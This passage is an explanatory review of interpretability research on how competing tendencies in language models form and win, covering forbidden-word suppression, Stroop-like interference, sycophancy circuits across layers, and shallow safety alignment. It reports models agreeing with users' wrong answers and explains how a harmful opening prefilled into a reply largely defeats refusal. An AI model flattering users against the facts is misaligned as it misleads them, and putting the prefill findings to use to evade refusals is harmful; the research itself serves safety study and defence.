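When its top answer was forbidden, the model usually gave its next-best one. For example, if its top choices were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" also made the similar words less likely, and the model answered "Tennis". "Tennis" was already a candidate, but it appeared in the output only when the leading answer became weaker.

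To find out which parts of the network were responsible, Wang and colleagues divided the final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: 1,024 from attention heads, 32 from feed-forward layers and one from the token's initial embedding. In the version that forbade a harmless word, they replaced the contributions one after another with those from the version that forbade the right answer, starting with the most suppressive. They did not recompute later layers, so the test measured only each component's direct effect on the output.

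Replacing 35 components, 28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers, suppressed the right answer as strongly as the real conflict did. Among the other 1,022 components, some suppressed the answer further and others promoted it, and together they roughly cancelled out. The larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion weights, needed 36 and 34 replacements respectively. In all three models, many components together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

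Wang and colleagues could not find a simple rule that the 35 components followed. The most important head directed 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another of the top dozen directed only 0.04% to it. A third head looked more like a suppressor than the second by both of the researchers' measures, yet contributed almost nothing. Despite considerable effort, they could not fully explain, for even one suppressing head, what determines where it attends.

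One head attended to "California" whether or not the word was forbidden, so a small change to the prompt could make the model fail on a question with no real conflict. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. Changing "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowered that probability to 17.7%, and the model's top answer became "San Francisco". Restoring the normal output of the strongest suppressing head raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, and restoring the top three heads and four feed-forward layers raised it to 94.3%.

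The same trick worked on the 13-billion-weight version. The researchers did not find a trick that worked on the largest version, but they had not examined its heads as closely.

### When the forbidden word gets through

*Forbidden Facts* covered only cases where suppression worked. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) also examined failures, using Qwen2.5 7B and 2,500 prompts with one-word answers. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the expected word, then told it not to use that word and sampled 16 replies.

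The instruction failed more often when the original tendency was stronger. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of replies when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

But the original probability alone didn't determine whether the model avoided the word. On prompts where it was at least 80%, greedy decoding avoided the word 465 times and produced it 438 times. The instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model avoided it and 19 points when it didn't. Some of that gap is inevitable, since a word that appears under greedy decoding must still have a high probability.

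On these prompts, the two parts of the network's last layer had opposite effects on the forbidden word's logit. The table shows each part's direct contribution after the instruction.

| Outcome | Feed-forward part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model used the word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. The larger difference was in the feed-forward part, so successful suppression in this layer came more from weaker support for the word than from stronger opposition to it. Measuring only the opposing heads would miss most of the difference.

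The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Even when a model avoids the word, the concept can still influence its text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that models told to avoid a concept kept the word out of their text, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text written without any mention of it.

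### A Stroop test for word meanings

Psychologists have long studied a similar conflict in people. In the Stroop test, people see a printed colour word and have to name the colour of its ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink colour differ, as when "red" is printed in blue, because reading the word interferes with naming the ink colour.

Han-yu Wang designed a version for language models in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026). A glossary in the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must then give a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The instructed answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word such as "class", which has no strong association with either answer.

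For each prompt, Wang calculated

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and defined interference as the average S for several control words minus S for "doctor". The unit is the nat, and one nat changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

On this example, Gemma 2 2B had an S of 16.6 with the control words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6 nats. An S of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a test that recorded only the model's choice would not have detected the interference.

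Wang tested 11 open-weight models on 176 redefined words. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to 2.71 nats in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. This means the usual meaning reduced the instructed word's probability advantage by a factor of 4 to 15. Larger models and instruction-tuned models tended to have less interference.

The usual meaning interfered more when it was stronger. Wang measured its strength by asking the model for a word related to "doctor" without any glossary and calculating how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each additional nat of this preference came with 0.086 nats more interference, or 0.114 after adjusting for factors such as word frequency and model size.

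If the glossary simply added a fixed amount to S and left the usual meaning at full strength, each additional nat of preference should produce roughly one more nat of interference. The measured increase is less than a tenth of that, which suggests that the glossary weakens most of the old association as well as supporting the new one. The relationship between preference and interference was stronger for arbitrary pairs such as "doctor" and "forest", and Wang found no clear relationship when a word was redefined as its opposite, such as "small" meaning "big".

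Wang also tried to restore the margin lost in five small models by patching in internal states from the control prompt. These experiments used only words redefined as their opposites. Patching three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the word's later mention) recovered 92% to 106% of the lost margin.

When Wang took the state for the new meaning from a different test item, the patch made the margin worse. The table shows the changes in Gemma 2 2B.

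| Source of the state for the new meaning | Instructed answer's logit | Usual answer's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The mismatched patch weakened the usual answer more than the correct patch did, but it weakened the instructed answer even more. Suppressing a competing behaviour therefore doesn't help if the desired behaviour is weakened more. The mismatched state usually came from an item with a different instructed answer, which may partly explain why the instructed answer weakened.

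### Comparing models with people

Models differ widely in how much interference they show compared with people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the original Stroop test, in which a written label replaced the ink colour, and compared the results with existing data from people.

| | Accuracy when word and colour match | Accuracy when they differ | Answered with the word when they differ |
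|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

The models' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the word and colour differed, compared with 5 points for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, accuracy fell by about 9 points, and the difference from people was no longer statistically clear.

The human and model tests were not equivalent. People had to respond quickly to coloured words, while the models had no time limit and read the colour as text. Nobody gave the text version to people. Hou and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of zero, so a high error rate can come from a small negative margin and doesn't necessarily mean that the written word had a strong effect.

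*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which can read images, also show interference on coloured words, and that the amount of interference depends on how the instruction is worded.

Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, but interference appears to be small in some of them. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) used an association test in which models sorted words under rules that either matched or contradicted stereotypes about gender and careers. Claude Sonnet 4 followed rules that contradicted the stereotypes 8.6 percentage points less often than rules that matched them. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.

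## Depth: which tendency forms first inside the network

The margin that decides a reply accumulates layer by layer. A model might therefore fail to ask a clarifying question because the tendency to answer directly forms in the early layers, before any tendency to ask.

### What it means to form first

A tendency forms at the layer where its effect becomes readable in the residual stream. Suppose a network has 40 layers, and a researcher uses the logit lens to read the margin of "Which" over "Aileen" at four of them. (The numbers are again invented.)

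| After layer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The tendency to ask a clarifying question forms first and is still stronger than the competing tendency halfway through the network. The model doesn't ask the question because it picks its next token from the final total across layers, and by then later layers have added enough to the competing tendency to outweigh it.

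An early tendency has one advantage, since every later layer can read it. In a 40-layer model, a signal at layer 10 that the user wants a quick fact could change what the next thirty layers compute. A tendency that forms at layer 38 can influence only the last two layers, but no other layers can undo it.

The layer at which a tendency seems to form also depends on how researchers look for it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, told Gemma 2 to play characters who agree with people out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three characters perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer tested. Removing the directions that separated them had little effect at layer 18 and the most effect at layers 22 to 26, while the logit lens showed almost no difference before about layer 23. Even at its peak, removing those directions changed the next-token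 prediction only about 6% as much as erasing the layer's entire state, so most of what the probes detected was not essential to the output.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Most research on depth concerns sycophancy, because a user who states a wrong answer creates a clear conflict between the correct answer and the user's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. In one version of each question, the user began by endorsing a randomly chosen wrong option, for example "I believe the right answer is B". The model had to reply with a single letter. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

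The researchers also varied who held the opinion. In some prompts the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert in the subject, and in others the opinion belonged to someone else ("they believe"). The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that person favoured.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
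| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

When users spoke for themselves, their claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed with them, except in Pythia. Every model agreed less often with a third person than with the user. When the speaker was an expert, the gap averaged about 14 percentage points.

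Wang and colleagues conclude that the models ignore expertise because they don't represent it internally, but their third-person results suggest otherwise. All four instruction-tuned models agreed with a third-person expert more often than with a third-person beginner, by 6 to 11 points, so they must have registered the difference. The evidence for the conclusion was a plot in which the models' internal states for the three levels of expertise overlapped. Such plots keep only the largest differences between prompts, so a smaller one may not show.

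The base models Pythia, OPT and Falcon had no preference training, yet they agreed with the user about as often as the other models, or more often, so this behaviour does not require preference training. This fits the high rates that Yang and colleagues found straight after pretraining. However, base models of that size and age score little better than guessing on MMLU, so on many questions they probably did not know the correct answer and repeated the only letter the prompt had favoured.

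### Following the answer through the layers

To see where the user's opinion takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and read the logits of the four options. They converted these into a Decision Score. For option x with logit l(x),

DS(x) = (l(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The leading option scores about 1 and the last one scores 0.

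The score shows the options' ranking and relative spacing, but it doesn't measure the size of the differences between them. Logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11 give practically the same scores as logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. A high score at a middle layer can therefore come from a lead too small to matter. The margin would show the size of that lead.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in layers 1 to 10, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it did, the user's answer pulled ahead and was dominant by layer 19. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar change at about layer 22.

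Wang and colleagues also used KL divergence to compare the full next-token predictions with and without the opinion. The predictions hardly differed until late in the network, then diverged sharply near layer 23 in Llama. The researchers interpret this as a second stage, in which the model's internal representation changes more deeply after its preference has shifted. But they used the logit lens to measure both the preference and the divergence, so the two results may reflect the same change. Two predictions can't differ much while both are still vague, and a small difference in preference will produce a large divergence once the network settles on a letter.

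A patching experiment then tested for a causal effect. Copying Llama's internal state from the plain question into the version with the opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement on plain questions to 47%, about the rate that a real opinion produces in this model.

The test shows little about where the agreement came from, because the researchers patched layer 32, the last in the network. By that layer the model has essentially finished its answer, so copying its state from one run to another mostly swaps the answers. The researchers chose layer 32 because the divergence peaked there, although elsewhere they place the peak near layer 23.

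### Overwritten, or prevented from forming

In the layer-by-layer scores from *When Truth Is Overridden*, the correct answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt included the user's opinion. Wang and colleagues write that opinions "prevent the emergence" of preferences based on fact. This result doesn't fit the paper's title, which suggests that the model first works out the correct answer and then replaces it with the user's.

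If the correct answer formed and was then overwritten, a researcher could find it partway through the run that produced the wrong reply, and removing whatever overwrote it should bring it back. If it never formed, the model could still have given the correct answer to a different prompt, but this run contained no finished answer for a late intervention to recover. Only removing the cause earlier in the network would help.

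Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found good evidence that stated opinions prevent the correct answer from forming. They studied the same Llama model and used only questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated an opinion. One layer at a time, they copied the last token's state from the plain run into the run with the opinion. They then measured how much of the correct answer's lost margin came back:

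recovery = (margin after copying − margin with opinion) / (margin without opinion − margin with opinion)

A recovery of 0 means that copying did nothing, and 1 means that it completely undid the effect of the opinion.

For comparison, they used a third prompt with no opinion and two of the option labels swapped. Helium, for example, might move from option D to option B, and the model would correctly change its letter. Copying the last token's plain state into this run had almost no effect until layer 17, because up to that point the later layers could still look up the right letter from the rest of the prompt.

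In the run with the opinion, copying began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion must have reached the last token by then, about five layers before the model retrieved any answer. The logit lens showed no sign of this, with all four options close to 25% until layer 16.

A small number of attention heads in the early layers carried the user's opinion. Removing them eliminated most of the sycophancy, while accuracy on plain questions fell only slightly. From layer 17 onwards, other heads retrieved the answer. The same heads did this whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, but when it did, they retrieved the user's option instead of the correct one.

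The early heads appear to carry the meaning of the user's opinion as well as its letter. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user only described the wrong answer, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Chen and colleagues found similar stages in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though more heads carried the opinion in those models.

In these cases the opinion formed earlier than the correct answer and determined the output by changing what later layers retrieved. Removing the opinion early let the model retrieve the correct answer again, so the knowledge was available even though the answer itself had not formed.

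The process seems to be different when the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, without suggesting another. Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same in both cases. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. Suppression would be much closer to overwriting. But the evidence is less direct, because the correct answer was already in the conversation and a head could encode it for other reasons.

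All of this concerns models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, probes could barely detect sycophancy at the end of the prompt, but detected it more easily as the model wrote its thinking tokens.

### Is the model trying to please the user?

The experiments so far treat sycophancy as a conflict between telling the truth and agreeing with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers another interpretation. Language models revise their answers when a prompt contains new information, which is usually what people want. On this view, a model is sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence.

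The experiments used multiple-choice questions that four recent models normally answered correctly: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each prompt added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and attributed it to the user, a neutral third party or a more credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. All of these sources could change the models' answers, but credible sources did so far more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the credible source's.

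If the models were trying to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the reply. In some trials, the researchers told the models that only a private grader would read their answer and that only factual accuracy counted. The user's wrong claim still shifted their answers about as much as when the user would read the reply. A separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on it.

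This is evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to win approval in that conversation. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing that they learned in training, since a habit can persist when the reason for it is absent. Like the models in Wang and colleagues' study, they also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They seem to give the user's claims some extra weight that the strength of the evidence doesn't explain.

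The model that resisted users' suggestions more also resisted good evidence more. In half of the test questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. System prompts that warned against sycophancy made the models less responsive to both users' suggestions and good evidence.

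Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed nearly the same, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original 1,000. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the original weights. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

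This interpretation fits the early heads in Llama well. A head that carries the content of a claim to the last token would be useful whenever a prompt contains information the model should use. Repeating that experiment with a claim from a textbook would show whether the same heads carry it. If they do, information in the prompt is competing with information from training, and much of what looks like a tendency to please is a tendency to treat claims in the prompt as true. This would also explain why base models behave this way.

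### When the right interpretation comes too late

A behaviour that forms late can be at a disadvantage even if nothing opposes it. In September 2024, a user told Google's Gemini that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank, then asked whether there was water there. Gemini said yes, since rivers have banks. The user then asked whether John could make an ATM transaction at this bank, and Gemini also said yes.

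Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, use this exchange to introduce the race conditions hypothesis. In computing, a race condition occurs when two processes run in parallel but the result is correct only if they finish in a certain order. Here, one process uses the word "fishing" to work out that "bank" means the side of a river. Another copies information about "bank" to the end of the question, where the model uses it to answer. Both take place over the same layers. If the second process copies the information before the first has settled the meaning of "bank", the answer may rest on the more common financial sense.

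The network can't go back to correct the mistake. Attention at layer 15 can use only the other tokens' representations at layer 15. If the tokens in the question no longer attend to "bank" by layer 20, a better interpretation of it at layer 25 comes too late to be used.

Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. They used words with two meanings, countries whose capital had supposedly been renamed, and professions where the prompt implied the person's gender. Each item had two yes/no questions with opposite answers, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%. Adding irrelevant sentences around the clue made the model much less accurate.

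The hypothesis requires a point after which the clue no longer matters. To find it, the researchers blocked attention to the clue in five layers at a time. Accuracy fell when the blocked layers were in the first half of the network and did not change when they were in the second half. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences raised accuracy, again only when done in the first half. The logit lens also began to show the model's final answer at around layer 20.

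They then copied the late interpretation of a word such as "bank" from the word's state in the second half of the network to its state in the first half, where the network could still use it to process the question. This corrected many wrong answers. The improvement could have come from the extra processing the state received by passing through some layers twice, so they repeated the test while holding the inserted state fixed across all the layers in between. Accuracy improved by a similar amount. The network had therefore already formed the correct interpretation, but too deep in its layers to use it for the question.

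The researchers counted a pair of questions as fixed if any combination of layers worked, which makes the improvement look larger than a single intervention could achieve. But random changes to the word's state, which also got many attempts, helped far less.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that timing within the network can decide a reply, but they concern how the network understands a word rather than how it chooses between trained tendencies. Something similar could happen with "Who played Annie?" if the network recognised that there are several films only after the state at the end of the question already contained "Aileen Quinn". Nobody appears to have tested this, but moving the state of "Annie" from a late layer to an earlier one would test it directly.

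### A concept that fades before the output

A concept can also be active in a network's middle layers but undetectable in its final layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As each model wrote, Lindsey measured how closely its internal state matched a direction representing that word.

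All nine models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation was clear about two thirds of the way through the network and fell back to the ordinary level by the last layer. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above that level there. Lindsey compares the pattern in the older models to an impulse to say the word and describes the representation in the newer ones as silent.

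Telling a model not to think about the word reduced the match, but in most models the word was still more active than unrelated words.

The signal may have faded because later layers removed the concept before it could affect the text, or because they converted it into a form that no longer matched the direction, since the last layers mainly prepare the next token. Lindsey did not test whether removing the concept from the middle layers changed the sentence. The result does show that a strong signal for a concept in the middle of the network is poor evidence that the model is about to express that concept. Opus 4.1 is several generations old, and more recent models may behave differently.

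### Comparing the depth of different tendencies

To say that one tendency forms before another, researchers need to measure both in the same model and with the same method. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) come closest to doing this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes for three properties at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high-stakes situations at layer 20.

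This ordering is weak evidence about which of the three tendencies forms first. Each probe had its own dataset, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The deception probes only had to distinguish system prompts that called the assistant honest from those that called it deceptive, while the sycophancy probes had to combine what the assistant said with whether the user's claim was true. Deception was also almost perfectly detectable at every layer from 11 to 20, so layer 12 was only marginally better than the rest of that range. The sycophancy probes were applied to replies that already contained the agreement, so they didn't measure when the decision to agree formed.

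Even for sycophancy alone, the depth varies with the measurement. The table collects the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the researchers measured | Layers (of 32) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Steering most changes whether the model judges a dialogue sycophantic | 6–10 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| The user's opinion starts to affect the answer | from about 12 | Chen and colleagues |
| The logit lens starts to favour the user's answer | 16–19 | Wang and colleagues |
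| A probe best separates sycophantic from honest replies | 19 | Bajwa and Poesio |

Yang and colleagues add that the layers where steering most increases sycophancy tend to differ from those where steering most reduces it. Sycophancy also covers several behaviours. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise differently, so these may well form at different depths.

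Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B. They used one direction for refusal, at layer 15, and two for sycophancy, at layer 15 for the prompt and layer 20 for the reply. They chose these layers because steering worked well there, which doesn't mean that the tendencies first appeared there. Sycophancy was harder to locate than refusal. After the researchers disabled the components that support refusal, restoring the single refusal direction brought back 94% of the lost signal. Replacing the reply direction for sycophancy with its value from a run with the opposite instruction removed only 30% of the instruction's effect. They studied the two behaviours on separate prompts, so refusal and agreement never competed.

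Jalal-Kamali provides the only measurement of this kind for clarifying questions. Starting at layer 16 of 80, a probe could predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would ask one. The probe predicted whether the model would ask or answer, but did not trace the two tendencies separately.

No published study appears to have compared the layers at which two or more trained tendencies form on prompts where they conflict. Such a study could use ambiguous questions that a model sometimes answers and sometimes responds to with a clarifying question, and patch the activations at each layer to find where support for each reply first appears. Without such a study, it is a guess that models answer too soon because the tendency to answer forms in earlier layers than the tendency to ask.

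## Order in the reply: how the opening decides the rest

Because each token in a reply becomes input to all the later ones, a tendency that loses at the first token competes for the rest of the reply on different terms. For a given prompt, the probability of a whole reply is

p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a user asks how to clear old files off a shared drive, and a good reply would include a warning about backups. The model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and then gives the warning 5% of the time. It opens with "Before", as in "Before you delete anything", 10% of the time and then gives the warning 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a warning is

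0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14

The warning appears in only 14% of replies, although one of the two openings almost guarantees it. With greedy decoding, the model would always open with "Sure", so a user might never see the warning.

For a single fixed prompt, opening with "Before" itself makes a warning more likely. The model draws its first token at random, and after that the text is the only difference between a "Sure" reply and a "Before" reply, so supplying "Before" by hand would also produce a warning 95% of the time. Across different prompts, however, the word can be just a symptom of the model already being about to warn. If a model opens with "Before" mainly when a request is risky, supplying that word for a harmless request won't produce useful warnings at the same rate.

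Even one token at the start of a reply can have a large effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Olmo 3 7B scored 76.6% on a set of maths problems when its reply began with a paragraph break. Adding one random token after the break cut the score to between 33% and 47%. The best of 500 two-token openings scored 78.4%, so a good opening helped much less than a bad one hurt. A token's effect needn't follow from its meaning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that first tokens such as "First" and "Okay" influence how long a model reasons, though neither word refers to length.

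An opening can't supply knowledge, however. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that a generic opening did not help models recall facts.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Refusal is the best-studied case, partly because refusals begin predictably. When Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that every refusal the same model gave to another set of harmful requests began with "I".

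These openings strongly affect even models without safety training. Qi and colleagues gave two base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often the resulting replies were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

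People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and a base model has learned this pattern from their text. It can therefore produce a refusal before safety training when its reply starts this way, though the longest opening is almost a refusal in itself and leaves little for the model to determine.

To see what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each position:

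D(k) = KL( p_chat(token k | prompt, earlier tokens) ‖ p_base(token k | prompt, earlier tokens) )

The chat model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were almost the same after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. If a reply doesn't begin with a refusal, the model has little tendency to refuse later.

They also found that limiting changes to the opening of the reply during further training can preserve the behaviour. Training Llama 2 on a harmless task, summarising chats, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the same training raised the rate only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate hardly moved in either case, so the evidence for this effect comes from one model.

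### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for each kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own replies. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, training has almost no chance to correct what follows a bad opening.

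Similarly, in the file example, if training raised the share of replies that open with "Before" from 10% to 99%, the warning would appear in 94% of replies. The chance of a warning after "Sure" could still be 5%, but an ordinary test would hardly reveal this because so few replies would open that way.

The lack of training examples with bad openings is a better explanation than the KL penalty, which Gu and colleagues also blame for limiting the change to the first few tokens. The formula for the optimum in preference training doesn't support blaming the penalty. With the same reward gap and β as in the Annie example, the optimum multiplies the odds of a warning by 148 after either opening. The model would then open with "Before" in 65% of replies and warn in 89% of those that still opened with "Sure", so a model that has changed only its opening has not reached that optimum.

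*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model reliably continues a reply in the way it began, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens.

Other behaviours may be affected too, because the start of a reply already shows much of what raters prefer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models and DPO models on only the first part of each reply in its preference data. The reward models could still judge complete replies, and the DPO models could still write them.

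### Teaching a model to recover

If the problem is a lack of examples, developers can add some. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. Neither people nor models would normally produce such text, because it reads oddly. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on these examples. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies.

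The original model continued a harmful answer in 42% of cases when the first 5 tokens were already written and in 57% when the first 40 were. After the extra training, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model in a general test of usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision later in the output by training a model to write an assessment of the request first, then the decision, then the reply. The effect of training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision, after which the trained and untrained models converge. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so the reply still depends on a few tokens, but these now come after an assessment.

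### Bringing the judgement back in mid-reply

A chat model's input contains markers that show whose turn it is. The assistant header is the marker just before the model's reply, so in safety training it also comes just before refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the header appears again in the middle of a reply.

Their method pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the reply stops. Otherwise the method discards the copy and the original reply continues from where it paused.

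When its reply already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time across four sets of requests. A version trained to recover, following Qi and colleagues, refused 47% to 61% of the time, and the ordinary model with a reinserted header refused 79% to 94%. Reinserting the header also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate, from below 25% after 100 tokens to above 95% even after 500.

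This is better evidence that a behaviour is present than a leading question can give. The header contains nothing about harm, whereas the request to reconsider business advice named the kind of analysis required. The header also rarely made Gemma refuse harmless requests. The rate of such refusals was at most 0.6% on any of seven standard benchmarks, and 6.2% on harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. The model could evidently tell harmful replies from harmless ones partway through, and a cue with no relevant content was enough to make it act on the difference.

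It is less clear whether the tendency to refuse was active while the model was writing the harmful text. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless replies much better at the inserted header than at the last token of the reply, so the header may have prompted a new judgement of text that the model had until then only been continuing. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues instead describe the header as unlocking a judgement that the model had already made.

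The probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate, but the harmful text was already in the context by then. Separate safety models that saw only the text caught 91% to 99.6% of the same harmful answers. The probes are more informative where the refusals failed to return. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the header restored fewer refusals, yet a probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies. The model encoded the harmfulness of these replies, but the header was not enough to make it refuse.

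### Does thinking first help?

A reasoning model writes its thinking tokens before the reply, which should help behaviours that wouldn't appear if the model answered immediately. The thinking often looks like reconsideration. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21% to 55% of responses from thinking models, compared with 3% to 15% from similar models without thinking. Thinking models also acknowledged uncertainty more often, in 25% to 85% of responses compared with 4% to 28%.

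However, thinking tokens also have an opening. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied when four open-weight models (Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi 4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B) decide whether to refuse a request. The requests included harmful ones and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

Ri and colleagues found that a probe on the model's internal state at the first thinking token predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing. They did not compare the probe with a classifier that read the whole request, so part of the probe's success may only reflect how dangerous each request looked.

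They next cut the thinking off at different points and sampled eight final replies from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the disagreement between them is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the thinking. A model that refused 95% of the time at every cut would score 0.19. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after this point. Agreement among replies from one cut shows that the model has a firm answer there, but if it replies without further thinking, it could still have reached a different firm answer by thinking for longer.

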